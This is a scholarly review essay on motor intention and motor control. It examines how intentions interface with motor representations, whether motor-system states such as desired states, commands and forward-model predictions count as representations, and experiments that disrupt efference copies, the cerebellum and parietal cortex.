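Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that seeing the cup cannot explain both states, because the woman might see it and decide to leave it alone. They also think it is not enough to say that her intention causes a motor representation with the right content. That would require translation from one format to the other, and nobody knows how that would work.

Their own solution is that some intentions borrow their content from motor representations. If a stranger points at a line on a map and says "Follow this route!", the sentence relies on the map, rather than a description, to specify the route. Similarly, the woman might intend to "do that", where "that" refers to an action by way of a motor representation of it. The contents of the intention and the motor representation then match because the motor representation helps to determine the content of the intention.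 Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that, just as the stranger has to know which line to point at, something must pick out the right motor representation for the intention to borrow from, and this is what the solution was supposed to explain.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie propose instead that a person has executable concepts of the actions she has learned to perform. A figure-skating fan who has never skated may recognize a triple salchow, but her concept of the jump will not help her do one. A person acquires an executable concept by doing the action, and learning links the concept to a motor schema, a stored outline of the movement with some values left open. For a reach, these might include the distance from hand to target, the speed of approach and the angle of the elbow. Intending to reach activates the schema, and attention and vision help fill in the values.

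Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, replies that the concept belongs to reasoning and the schema to the motor system, so the link between them is where the problem arose. I think he is only partly right. A learned association could explain, without any translation, why an intention to reach activates a reaching schema and not a kicking one. It is less clear how the association could explain why the schema is filled in with the blue cup's values, particularly if she has never seen that cup before.

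Another option is to deny that the formats differ. Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani defended this "same format thesis" in 2018 as a way to solve the problem without translation. If intentions were in a motor format, the motor system could use them directly. The main difficulty is that a motor format does not seem able to express the intention to cross seven unspecified bridges. So at most, part of an intention's content could be in a motor format.

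Shepherd, for example, thinks that an intention to act now can have both propositional and motor contents, so that it can figure in reasoning and also guide movement directly. His evidence comes from experiments in which people move a hidden hand and see only a cursor, whose path the experimenters have rotated away from the hand's real direction. In a study by Mazzoni and Krakauer, participants learned about the rotation after a few attempts and compensated by aiming at a neighbouring target, which corrected their error immediately. Then, although they knew what they were doing, their movements began to drift, because the motor system kept adapting to the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went.

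In a later study by Day and colleagues, participants reported where they were aiming before each movement. The automatic adaptation was greatest around the place where they aimed most often and fell off with distance from it. Shepherd concludes that the intention specifies a direction in terms the motor system can use. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answer that two closely coordinated states in different formats would produce the same results. The experiments show that a conscious aim affects what the motor system learns, but not what format the aim has. Another question is how the two contents of a single intention come to match. Shepherd says that combining formats is a problem for all of cognitive science and that learning may solve it, which amounts to accepting that some translation takes place.

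Burnston, in *Bayes, Predictive Processing, and the Cognitive Architecture of Motor Control*, rejects the assumption behind all these proposals, that a single continuous hierarchy runs from reasoning down to the muscles. He argues that the motor system can select goals itself. In an experiment he describes, Franklin and Wolpert shifted a cursor while people were moving it towards a target. Participants corrected for the shift only if it was going to persist and so affect the outcome. The correcting muscle activity began as little as 90 milliseconds after the shift, before participants could have consciously recognized it. On this view an intention can draw attention to a target or cue a skill the motor system already has, as when a tennis coach calls for a forehand, without having to specify a movement.

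The natural objection is that the goal still has to come from somewhere. If a man reaching for a glass of gin learns that it contains petrol, he will stop, although the glass has not moved or changed shape. Burnston replies that the motor system might represent the action together with its expected taste. That could explain why the man stops if he smells petrol, but if a friend tells him, he has to understand a sentence and believe it. Burnston could say that the new belief merely biases the motor system against the glass. But the belief has to bias the system against the right glass, so some of the interface problem remains. His account does make the problem smaller, because it does not require an intention to determine the details of a movement. That seems to me the most useful step in any of these papers.

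### Is "intention" the right word?

Brozzo argues that many of the states Pacherie calls motor intentions are not intentions. She sets three conditions for intentions. What an intention represents should be accessible to consciousness, and the person should be able to combine the intention with other attitudes in reasoning. The intention should also be consistent with the person's beliefs and other intentions, or else the person is being irrational. For example, someone who intends to finish a paper today and also to spend the whole day at the beach is open to criticism.

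Her counterexample is an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod. People moved a stylus to a target while seeing only a line on a screen, and the experimenters made the line deviate from the hand's true path. When the deviation was small, participants corrected for it automatically and reached the target, but they believed their hands had gone straight there. On Pacherie's model, they had a motor intention to move along the path their hands actually took. This conflicted with what they believed they were doing, but nobody would call them irrational, because they had no access to the motor intention.

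Brozzo reserves the term "motor intention" for a smaller group of states that meet her conditions. The same participants intended to reach towards the target, wherever it was. They knew this, could have worked it out from the instructions, and would have been acting irrationally if they believed they had been told to do the opposite. There is evidence that the motor system also represents reaching at this level of generality. How detailed such intentions are may vary between people. A pianist may be aware of alternating her thumb and middle finger in a trill, but probably not of the order in which her hand muscles contract.

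Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that motor intentions meet the consistency condition indirectly. Proximal intentions constrain them at the start, and monitoring at all three levels normally detects and reduces any discrepancy that develops. This explains why a person's movements usually fit her plans, but it doesn't show that she intends every detail of them. Her heart rate also fits her plans when she runs for a bus, though she doesn't intend it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie are more convincing when they ask whether the disagreement is about anything more than terminology. "Motor intention" is a reasonable label for a state that represents a goal and whose function is to bring it about, as long as nobody infers from the label that the person knows about the state or can be criticized for it.

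In *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*, Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether a chain of such states exists. Getting a glass of milk consists of walking to the fridge, opening it, taking out the carton and so on, and each of these has smaller parts. Researchers often assume that control in the brain has the same structure, with a goal that causes actions and actions that cause movements. But nothing can cause its own parts, so getting the milk cannot cause the walking. If a goal does cause the walking, it must be a separate state, and the description of the action is no evidence that this state exists.

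Causal influence in the brain also runs upwards, since feedback from a movement affects higher levels, and sideways, since neighbouring movements affect each other. When people say "tulip", for example, they round their lips for the "u" before they have pronounced the "t". Uithol and colleagues compare the resulting structure to a mesh rather than a tree. They do not deny that goals have some kind of priority, and they suggest ordering states by how long they last, with stable representations of goals at the top and brief representations of movements at the bottom.

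They also note that Pacherie and others treat intentions as discrete, simple states. If control is a mesh, the woman's intention to drink coffee may be a pattern across many brain states that changes as she acts, rather than a single state. Pacherie's three levels could still describe three jobs that the brain has to do, but a neuroscientist looking for three separate states, each activating the next, might not find them.

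### When the intention causes the movement by the wrong route

Pacherie introduced motor intentions partly to solve the old problem of causal deviance. According to the causal theory of action, a movement is an action because mental states such as an intention cause it. But suppose that John intends to kneel and propose marriage. When he sees his beloved, he is so overcome with emotion that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement he intended, but sinking to his knees was not an action. Philosophers have found it difficult to say how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be an action.

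Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that in many such cases the causal chain leaves out motor intentions. This seems right about John. No motor representation of kneeling guided his legs, and if somebody had bumped into him on the way down, his motor system would not have corrected the movement to bring him to his knees. The proposal is better than just requiring that the intention cause the movement "in the right way", because it identifies a mechanism that researchers can look for.

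This proposal does not cover every case. Imagine that John has practised kneeling so often that a wave of panic sets off the routine before he has decided to begin. A motor representation guides his legs, but he has not knelt on purpose. To exclude this case, we have to add that his intention must produce the motor representation in the right way, and explaining how it does so is the interface problem again. Other causal chains go wrong after the motor intention is in place. Suppose the woman means to wake her brother by banging her cup on the table, but it slips from her hand and the smash wakes him. Motor representations therefore fill one gap in the causal theory, between intending and moving, but leave others open.

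### Personal or subpersonal?

Some features of a motor intention make it look like a state of the whole person. It can represent an outcome she wants, such as grasping a cup, and help bring it about. Its content depends on her larger plans and what she knows. She may have some access to it through motor imagery, the experience of imagining oneself acting. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out, however, that she might be aware only of the sensations she imagines and not of the motor representation behind them.

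Other features make a motor intention look like a state of a part of the agent. It usually works automatically, it is constrained by joints and muscles rather than by the norms of reasoning, and it can conflict with the agent's beliefs without making her irrational. For reasons like these, Mylopoulos and Pacherie called motor representations subpersonal in an earlier paper. Shepherd questions the evidence for this. He says that a special format is not enough, because conscious states come in many formats, and that the speed of some motor processes does not show that all motor representations are inaccessible.

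For the reasons Drayson gives, conscious access cannot settle the matter either way. A better guide is whether the state can be among the woman's reasons for acting. If we ask her why she reached for the cup, she can tell us, and "to get hold of it" describes both something she was doing and something her motor system represented. If we ask why she opened her fingers nine centimetres rather than eight, she has no reason to give, and the explanation has to come from her motor system.

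## Are the internal states of the motor system representations?

The way the woman opens her fingers depends on states of her motor system, which neuroscientists usually describe as representing, for example, the size of the cup or the position of her hand. But a series of causes can produce an appropriate response even if none of them represents anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey therefore set what he called the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to show how it functions as one, as maps and fuel gauges do.

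Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms, until it breaks an electrical contact and the heating goes off. The bend varies reliably with the temperature. But once we have said that warmth bends the strip and that the bend breaks the contact, saying that the strip represents the temperature seems to add nothing. Ramsey made this complaint about "receptors", states that reliably vary with something in the world. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) summarizes the complaint as being that calling such a state a representation only means that it is a reliable link in a causal chain. Fred Dretske had argued in 1988 that the strip does represent the temperature, on the grounds that engineers put it in the circuit because its bend indicates the temperature. This disagreement matters for motor control because much of the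 evidence that neurons represent movements consists of correlations between neural activity and movement.

### Three accounts of what a representation does

Grush bases his account on the emulator, his term for a forward model. If the brain sends motor commands to the emulator but not to the muscles, the emulator can run without the body. Grush thinks that people imagine moving this way, and that they can also use the emulator to work out what an action would lead to before they try it. A thermostat's strip, by contrast, takes up its 18-degree position only when it is at 18 degrees, and the thermostat cannot use it to find out how warm the room would be after another hour of heating.

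Gładziejewski proposes four conditions. Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, explains them using ordinary maps:

- Structural resemblance: parts of the representation correspond to parts of what it represents, and the relations between the parts match too. If one town is west of another, its dot is further to the left.
- Action guidance: the system uses this resemblance to act, so a poorer resemblance makes failure more likely.
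- Decouplability: the representation can guide action while the thing it represents is not affecting it. Someone in Buenos Aires can use a map of Tokyo to plan a trip there.
- Error detection: the system can find out that the representation is wrong, as a walker does when her map keeps leading her astray.

Gładziejewski offers these conditions as jointly sufficient. A state that meets all four is similar enough to familiar representations to count as one, but a state that fails one might still represent in some other way. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, compare this reasoning with calling the heart a pump. The heart counts as a pump because it moves fluid by mechanical action, as ordinary pumps do.

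On Nicholas Shea's account, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state represents something in the world when the relation between them explains how the system succeeds at a task. A task is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution or learning has favoured. The relation can be a structural correspondence or a correlation, so a representation does not have to resemble anything. Suppose a group of neurons in the woman's brain fires in a way that correlates with both the position of the cup and the pattern of light on her retina. Her hand closes on the cup and not on the light, so the correlation with the cup's position explains her success. On Shea's account, the firing therefore represents where the cup is.

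In the comparator model, a desired state and a motor command specify what should happen rather than describe the world, much as a shopping list does. As Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1957, if a man's shopping doesn't match his list, the mistake is in the shopping. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, call the content of such states imperative, and the content of states that describe the world indicative. An imperative state is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. This still counts as getting something right or wrong, but tests for representation that were designed for descriptions, such as maps, do not always fit imperative states.

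### The desired state

Ramsey's complaint about receptors does not apply to the desired state. That state specifies the woman's hand being at the cup, and her hand is not there yet, so its being there cannot have caused the state. But the desired state does not pass Grush's test by itself, because it is not an emulator. It gives the controller a target but no information about where the arm is now or where a command would take it.

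The desired state clearly meets only some of Gładziejewski's conditions for representation. It guides action before the situation it specifies exists. The motor system also computes the difference between desired and estimated position, which looks like error detection, but a large difference early in the reach shows only that the hand has some way to go, not that the desired state is mistaken. Whether the state resembles anything depends on how the brain specifies the goal. A single value, such as an elbow angle, has no parts whose relations could match those of the finished reach, though a pattern specifying where each finger should be on the cup might.

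Shea's account applies most easily to the desired state. If this state tends to bring the hand to the cup, and this explains why the reach succeeds, then the state has the imperative content that the hand be at the cup. The main doubt is whether the state exists, since optimal feedback control doesn't use a desired state for each moment. Something would still have to determine which object the hand is supposed to reach, but that could be a setting of the controller, and it is harder to say what content a setting has.

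### The motor command

Of the three posits, the motor command is most like a mere link in a causal chain. It travels from the brain down the spinal cord and makes muscles contract. Thomson and Piccinini recognize that if causing a movement were enough to represent it, the electrical activity in muscle fibres would represent movement too, and nobody describes muscles that way. They reply that a motor representation is a command that the brain and spinal cord put together from the animal's goals, sensations and recent movements, whereas muscles only receive that command.

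This is a real difference, but their definition does not capture it. On this definition, a state within an agent's representational system represents an outcome if the system has the function of producing that state to cause that outcome. Muscle activity also has the function of causing movement. The definition excludes muscle activity only if we have already decided that muscles are not part of a representational system, which a definition of representation should help us decide.

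The motor command drives an emulator but is not one itself. It guides action, and it can occur without the movement it calls for. The motor cortex of paralysed patients, for example, still produces signals that researchers have used to control artificial limbs. The command meets Gładziejewski's other two conditions less well. More firing may produce more force, but this is a relation between two quantities, not a match between the parts of two structures. The motor system can also detect an error in the command only indirectly, from where the hand ends up.

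On Shea's account, the command probably has content, but it is hard to say what. During a normal reach, the same firing correlates with muscle force, the speed and direction of the hand, and grasping a cup. Thomson and Piccinini review a long dispute about which of these best describes what neurons encode in the primary motor cortex, an area with direct connections to the spinal cord. Experimenters can separate some of these possibilities, for instance by adding a weight so that the same movement needs more force. However, what the neurons encode seems to change with posture, task and learning, so there may be no single answer.

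Thomson and Piccinini think that the efference copy inherits the imperative content of the motor command, and they find it paradoxical for a motor representation not to control behaviour directly. But the forward model uses the copy as information about which command was sent. In a restaurant, similarly, the cook uses an order slip as an instruction, while the accountant uses the carbon copy as a record. If content depends on use, the command and its efference copy could have different contents even if their patterns of firing are identical.

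### The forward model's prediction

The forward model's prediction has the strongest claim to be a representation. While feedback about the woman's hand is on its way, the prediction stands in for the hand's present position. It guides her reach, and the motor system can detect errors in it by comparing predicted with actual feedback. As Shea's account requires, the correlation between the prediction and the hand's real position explains why she reaches the cup without overshooting. When Miall and colleagues disrupted the cerebellum, people made the reaching errors we would expect if they had lost a signal that stood for the hand's current position.

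Structural resemblance depends on how the brain makes the prediction. Grush describes a working model of the arm, which would resemble it, and a stored list of past cases, which would not in any obvious way. He assumes that the brain uses something closer to a model, but calls this an empirical question. Thomson and Piccinini favour the same view because forward models seem to be sensitive to the physical features of the body and of the objects people handle. One test would be to have people practise moving a heavy object with a bent arm and then move it with a straight arm. A list would return the nearest stored case and produce a characteristic error, whereas a model of the arm could predict the new movement without further practice.

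Philosophers disagree most about decouplability. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, argues that a prediction used to control a movement cannot be detached from that movement. The prediction comes just before the next feedback and just after the last, which keeps updating it. He points out that even Andy Clark and Grush, who in 1999 called emulators "decoupleable" surrogates, conceded that basic motor emulation is not fully independent of ongoing input. Someone can imagine a catch without a ball, but Gallagher holds that this detachment makes imagining something different from a part of catching.

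Mark Rowlands replied that the only decoupling we can reasonably demand is the possibility of error. If a cricketer points his fingers up when he should have pointed them down, he has lost track of the ball, although he is still trying to catch it. Gallagher answered that being wrong is different from being offline, because someone who imagines an action he will never perform is offline but isn't misrepresenting anything.

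Gallagher is right about this difference, but a prediction can continue when the thing it predicts is absent, even if the system isn't offline. Mormyrid fish produce a weak electric field and find nearby objects by the distortions they cause. Thomson and Piccinini describe how a copy of the command to discharge gives rise to a "negative image" of the expected sensation, which cancels the response to the fish's own field. If experimenters add an artificial field after every discharge, the negative image changes within minutes to cancel that too. In experiments in the early 1980s, Curtis Bell found that the changed image persisted for a while after he switched off the artificial field. The fish's own commands were still producing a prediction of an input that no longer arrived.

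This satisfies Gładziejewski's condition as Facchin explains it, which requires only that the represented thing not affect the representation while the representation guides action. Under Grush's stricter test, the circuit that makes predictions about the woman's hand during a real reach must also run when she imagines reaching. Brain scans that show activity in the same region during both would not establish this, because a region can contain many circuits.

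### Has anyone observed a neural representation?

Most philosophers treat representations as theoretical posits, which we should believe in if the theories that use them are good enough. Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists routinely observe them. On their account, to observe a motor representation, a researcher must establish that a neural signal correlates with a future state of the body or its surroundings, that a range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar future states, and that the signals cause the movements that bring those states about.

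Thomson and Piccinini think that experiments have repeatedly established all of this. In 1982, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex while monkeys moved a hand in one of eight directions. Many neurons each fired most before movements in one particular direction. As evidence of causation, Thomson and Piccinini cite experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the motor cortex. A brief pulse usually makes a muscle twitch. But when Michael Graziano and colleagues continued the stimulation for about half a second in monkeys that were free to move, the animals made whole actions, such as bringing a hand to the mouth or reaching out as if to grasp something.

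They also report evidence for an efference copy in the eye-movement system. Neurons near the surface of the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, respond to moving things, but their activity falls when the animal moves its own eyes. This happens even in complete darkness, so visual input cannot be the cause. It also happens when the animal tries to move its eyes while the eye muscles are paralysed, so the cause cannot be a sensation of the eyes moving. A connection from deeper neurons, which help command the movement, could carry the copy.

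Facchin does not dispute results of this kind. His argument is about structural representations, which some philosophers, including Piccinini in later work, regard as central to explanation in cognitive neuroscience. Observing one would require finding neural activity that meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Facchin argues that nobody has found this in single neurons, in maps made up of many neurons, or in the whole range of responses a group of neurons can give.

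The best-known motor example is the map of the body in the motor cortex, where neighbouring areas mostly control neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin objects that this arrangement does not guide action, because the body would move just as before if the neurons changed places but kept all their connections. He also cites a study in which Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. The rats eventually learned to use the sensors equally well whether or not the connections followed the layout of the body map. This evidence is weaker than the thought experiment, because the rats learned faster when the connections did follow the layout, and because changing the connections also changed which sensor each neuron received signals from.

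His other objection is that the parts of the map do not correspond one-to-one to parts of the body. Many sites in the motor cortex control several body parts, and one study found that such sites became more common during development, as control of movement improved. Defenders can say that a map need not be perfect. Lee and Calder, for example, ask for a correspondence only as close as the task requires. Facchin accepts that a map can contain a few mistakes and still be a map, such as when it uses a single dot for Paris and Rome, but not if nearly every dot stands for several cities.

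The two sides disagree about what counts as observing a representation. Thomson and Piccinini require a mapping from a range of signals to a range of outcomes, and the neurons tuned to direction provide one. Facchin requires a resemblance between the parts of a single pattern of activity and the parts of what it represents. The same recordings can therefore meet the standard in *Neural Representations Observed* but fail the one in *Neural Representations Unobserved*.

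Neither standard settles whether the comparator model's states are representations. A thermostat's strip would meet Thomson and Piccinini's criteria for sensory representations, because its positions carry information about temperature, map systematically onto a range of temperatures and control the heating. Anyone who accepts Ramsey's challenge will want stricter criteria. Facchin concentrates on how neurons respond to external stimuli, because this makes it easier to tell what a response might represent. That method is poorly suited to finding a forward model's prediction, which depends on a command from inside the brain.

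Facchin also points out that representation is a relation, so recording from neurons can reveal at most the vehicle, just as looking at a man can't tell us that he is an uncle unless we know about his family. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, avoids the question of observation by comparing representations to electrons. Following Ian Hacking, he argues that we should believe in an unobservable thing if we can manipulate it in ways that have observable effects. For representations, this means that changing what a state represents should change behaviour. Stimulating the motor cortex changes a cause of movement, but we need a further argument to show that it changes behaviour by changing what the state represents.

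### Is the content only a gloss?

Frances Egan thinks computational theories need internal states but do not need them to have everyday content, such as "the hand is to the left of the cup". In a 2014 paper, she discussed Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's account of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. On her view, the theory proper is that a mechanism computes a mathematical function, here the difference between two vectors. Talk of hands and cups is a gloss that scientists add to show how computing that function helps a person reach. She defended this deflationary view at greater length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

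The comparator model suits this view well. A Kalman filter can track a ship, an aircraft or an arm, and its equations don't specify which. If we connected the woman's forward model to a ship with similar dynamics, it would compute the same function, but we would no longer say that it predicted the position of her hand.

This shows that the equations alone do not determine everyday content, but not that the content depends on what scientists find useful to say. The woman's forward model is connected to her arm and was trained on errors in predicting that arm's movements. These are facts about her, and they help to explain why the computation gets her hand to the cup. Shea would say that they give the prediction its content. Egan can accept the same facts and reply that they explain the woman's success without our calling anything content. No measurement of the motor system could settle this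 part of the disagreement, because Shea and Egan would expect the same results.

Gallagher is more sceptical. He suspects that "representation" is at best a scientific abstraction standing in for an explanation nobody has yet given. He prefers to explain skilled action by continuous interaction between brain, body and surroundings. On this approach, a fielder's fingers adjust to the ball's flight as part of a single process, and we need not posit a stage at which the brain represents where the ball will be.

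Interaction with the ball cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some process in the fielder has to make up for the delay in feedback, as a forward model would. Clark and Grush accepted that an emulator circuit is also a small dynamical system, and asked which description is more useful. To explain why a fielder's hand goes to the wrong place when a prediction is inaccurate, it helps to know what was being predicted. With a purely dynamical description, we could trace each step that led to the error, but we could not identify it as an error.

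### Predictions in place of commands

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, keeps the predictions but drops the motor commands. Friston set out the contrast with optimal control in *What Is Optimal about Motor Control?* (2011), and Adams, Shipp and Friston applied the theory to the anatomy of the motor system in *Predictions not commands* (2013). On their account, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that sensors in the muscles will produce once the arm has moved. At first the prediction is false. Reflex circuits in the spinal cord respond to the mismatch between the predicted and actual signals by contracting the muscles until the movement makes the prediction true.

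In *Radical predictive processing*, top-down predictions replace both efference copies and separate inverse models. The desired state becomes an expectation that the hand will be at the cup. Some of the inverse model's work remains, because something must still derive the expected muscle sensations from the expectation about the hand, and the spinal reflexes must turn those sensations into contractions.

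In *Embodied Skillful Performance*, Hipólito, Baltieri and colleagues use active inference to argue against "instructionism", the view that skilled movement consists in following explicit instructions inside the agent. They also reject a weaker version, on which the instructions work only in an able body and suitable surroundings, as genes can code for proteins only inside a functioning cell. But their argument is about instructions, and a theory can posit representations without positing instructions. A prediction about the woman's arm can be wrong, and in active inference it also helps bring about what it predicts. It therefore resembles what Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which describes and directs at the same time. The wider predictive approach also has non-representational versions, though Facchin, who is sympathetic to them, says they have remained marginal.

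The anatomical evidence does not show whether outgoing motor signals are commands or predictions. Adams and colleagues argue that the connections descending from the motor cortex resemble those that carry top-down signals in the visual system. Thomson and Piccinini, who defend efference copies against Clark's doubts, cite spinal neurons that are crucial for movement and also send branches to a structure that sends signals to the cerebellum. This shows that the cerebellum receives a copy of an outgoing signal, but not whether the signal is a command or a prediction.

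A more informative test would vary the force that a movement needs while keeping the movement the same. If the woman's cup is heavier, the command to her muscles has to change, but a prediction of her arm's position need not, since her reflexes could supply the extra force. In 1968, Edward Evarts reported that many neurons in monkeys' motor cortex followed the force of a movement more closely than the position of the limb, which fits commands better. Friston's supporters can answer that receptors in the tendons sense force, so the brain could predict that as well. But the more of these details they add to the prediction, the harder it is to distinguish from a command.

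Experiments on animals without sensation in a limb create a sharper problem for active inference. In 1979, Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi reported that monkeys could still point accurately at targets after surgery had removed sensation from their arm, even when they couldn't see it. If a reflex stops the arm when feedback matches the prediction, these monkeys should have had difficulty stopping in the right place. The springiness of their muscles may have brought the arm to rest, so the result counts against the simplest version of active inference but does not refute the theory.

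### Motor cortex as a dynamical system

Dynamical accounts challenge a different assumption, that each neuron in the motor cortex encodes some feature of the movement. In 2012, Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues described the activity of many neurons at once as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. As monkeys reached, the point followed a partly rotating path, although the reaches were not rhythmic. The path's starting point depended on the neurons' activity while the monkey prepared to reach. Dynamical accounts therefore explain a neuron's firing mainly by the previous state of the network and the connections between its neurons, rather than by a feature of the movement that the neuron represents.

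In this account, the desired state might correspond to part of the preparatory activity that determines the starting point. The motor command corresponds to the population's combined output to the spinal cord. The account allows for a forward model, possibly in the cerebellum, but doesn't require one.

Thomson and Piccinini argue that the dispute is about how the motor cortex represents, not whether it does. They quote a 2015 modelling paper by David Sussillo, Churchland and others, which says that the model contains "an implicit representation" of upcoming muscle activity. A population of neurons represents something implicitly, in their sense, if extracting the information from it takes a lot of further computation. They say that, by this standard, the cells at the back of the eye implicitly represent faces. The standard is therefore very easy to meet. Their case is stronger for the motor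 cortex because circuits in the spinal cord use its output to produce the right muscle activity.

A 2025 experiment by Emily Oby and colleagues, *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, supports part of the dynamical account. Monkeys controlled a computer display through electrodes in the motor cortex, and the experimenters challenged them to produce their usual sequences of neural activity in reverse order. The monkeys could not do it, so the connections within the network probably limit which patterns can follow which. However, this limit concerns the vehicles, and the order of the patterns could be fixed even if each pattern stood for something.

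Stimulation could better test what the patterns do. Suppose a certain pattern accompanies leftward movement of the hand. If spinal circuits use it as a command to move left, adding it artificially should push the hand left at any stage of the reach. If its effect depends entirely on what the network was already doing, adding it might push the hand left early in the reach but push it right, or not move it at all, a moment later.

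## What happens when motor signals are disturbed in experiments?

Stimulating or silencing part of the brain can help show whether its activity causes movement, but most research on intention in the human brain only records activity.

### What brain scans leave open

In a typical scanning experiment, people choose which button to press on some trials and follow a cue on others. Researchers look for brain areas that are more active when people choose. In *The Brain in (Willed) Action*, Seghezzi, Zirone and colleagues (2019) combined 17 imaging studies of motor intention with 14 of the sense of agency. They linked intention to the pre-supplementary motor area (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe), the front of the insula and parts of the parietal cortex.

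Suppose the pre-supplementary motor area becomes active whenever the woman decides to reach for her cup. This activity might cause her movement, another area might cause both, or the motor command might cause the activity, for instance because the area receives an efference copy. Activity that comes before a movement need not cause it. A car's brake lights come on before it slows down, but removing the bulbs would not stop the car from braking. Brain scans are also poor at timing, since they measure changes in blood flow that take seconds to develop.

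Even the link between the activity and intention can be unclear. In *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017) reviewed 15 studies in which people decided what to do, when to do it, or whether to do it at all. The three decisions activated partly different brain areas. But in a large database of imaging studies of action, the researchers found the same division in tasks where people responded to cues. They suggest that intention relies on areas that select and inhibit actions in general.

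An intervention changes one variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Some philosophers define causation in terms of interventions. If a researcher silences a brain area with a drug and a movement changes, the result can't be explained by a common cause or by the movement affecting the area. In practice, interventions on the brain have side effects, such as when stimulation spreads to other areas, makes muscles twitch or startles people. If silencing an area doesn't change the movement, this is only weak evidence that the area isn't normally involved, because other pathways may take over. And if stimulating an area produces a movement, this shows that activity in the area can cause the movement, but not that it normally does.

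### Interrupting the copy of a command

In 2002, Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz reported an intervention on the proposed route for the efference copy of eye movements, from the superior colliculus through the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus to the frontal eye field. According to *Thalamic mediodorsal nucleus and its participation in spatial working memory processes*, they identified relay neurons in the thalamus by electrically stimulating the frontal eye field, and found that these neurons were especially active just before a saccade, as would be expected whether they carried a copy of the motor command or the command itself.

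They used the double-step task to separate the two. Suppose a monkey is looking straight ahead when one target flashes 10 degrees to the right and another flashes 10 degrees above the first. Both disappear before the monkey moves its eyes, and it has to look at the two remembered places in turn. The second target flashed up and to the right of where the monkey was looking, but after the first saccade its location is straight up. A monkey that did not account for its first saccade would look up and to the right again, landing 10 degrees too far to the right.

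Sommer and Wurtz silenced the relay in two monkeys by injecting a drug. Single saccades to visible targets remained accurate, so these movements did not need a command from the relay. In the double-step task, the second saccades shifted in the direction expected if the monkeys had partly failed to register the first. The shift was about a fifth of what a complete loss of the copy would produce, or 2 degrees in the example. It appeared only when the first saccade went towards the side opposite the injection.

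The effect is small, so other sources of information may also contribute, such as sensations from the eye muscles or signals from a second pathway. *Decoding Target Distance and Saccade Amplitude from Population Activity* describes a similar result for a parietal area called LIP. Inactivating LIP did not impair single saccades to visible targets, but it delayed the second saccade of a pair.

Recordings from visual neurons are better evidence of prediction than a copy of a command, which is not itself a prediction. Each of these neurons normally responds to one part of the visual field. *A History of Corollary Discharge* reports that neurons in LIP took 70 milliseconds to respond to a stimulus in their part of the field, but began to respond 80 milliseconds before the eyes moved when a saccade was about to bring a stimulus into that part. Neurons in the frontal eye field behave similarly.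 In 2006, Sommer and Wurtz silenced the thalamic relay again and found that this anticipatory response became much smaller. The copy therefore helps to produce activity that corresponds to what the animal is about to see.

### Disrupting the cerebellum during a reach

In *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007) tested whether the cerebellum helps to predict the position of a moving arm. Participants moved their right arm slowly to the right without being able to see it. At a tone, they had to reach quickly up and to the left, towards a target they had seen earlier. On a random half of the trials, they received three magnetic pulses over the cerebellum, 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds after the tone.

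In 32 participants, pulses over the cerebellum increased the final error by 1.7 cm. Much of this increase was probably not specific to the cerebellum, because pulses over the neck, motor cortex or parietal cortex, and startling clicks without any pulses, increased the error by 1.1 to 1.2 cm. The difference between cerebellar pulses and these controls was statistically reliable but only about half a centimetre.

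The initial direction of the reach is more informative, because participants had not yet had time to correct it. If the motor system relied on an old estimate of where a right-moving hand was, it would plan the reach from a point too far to the left, and the reach would start out rotated clockwise. Cerebellar pulses rotated the reaches clockwise by 5.1 degrees on average. In another 13 people, whose arms were moving left at the tone, the rotation was 2.8 degrees anticlockwise. When nine people held their arms still, so that an old estimate would remain correct, the rotation was 1.7 degrees clockwise and did not differ reliably from the control conditions.

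A twitch or a startle would probably not change direction with the arm's movement. The asymmetry between 5.1 and 2.8 degrees suggests that the pulses also had a small effect of another kind, perhaps the one that appeared when the arm was still. But most of the error fits an estimate of the hand's position that was 138 milliseconds out of date.

The experiment is good evidence that the cerebellum helps keep this estimate current and that reaching depends on the estimate. But it does not isolate the forward model, because the pulses might have disturbed the prediction itself, its combination with feedback, or the transmission of the result to the areas that planned the reach. Any of these could leave the motor system with old information.

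### Separating the urge to move from movement

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget, Angela Sirigu and colleagues describe stimulating the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery for tumours. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, patients reported wanting to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. With stronger stimulation, patients believed they had moved or spoken, although electrodes on their muscles detected no activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved their mouths or limbs but denied having done so.

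The urge to move, the belief that one has moved and the movement itself can therefore occur separately. This counts against the simple view that whatever activity produces an urge thereby moves the body. It also makes reports of intention an unreliable guide to which activity controls the muscles.

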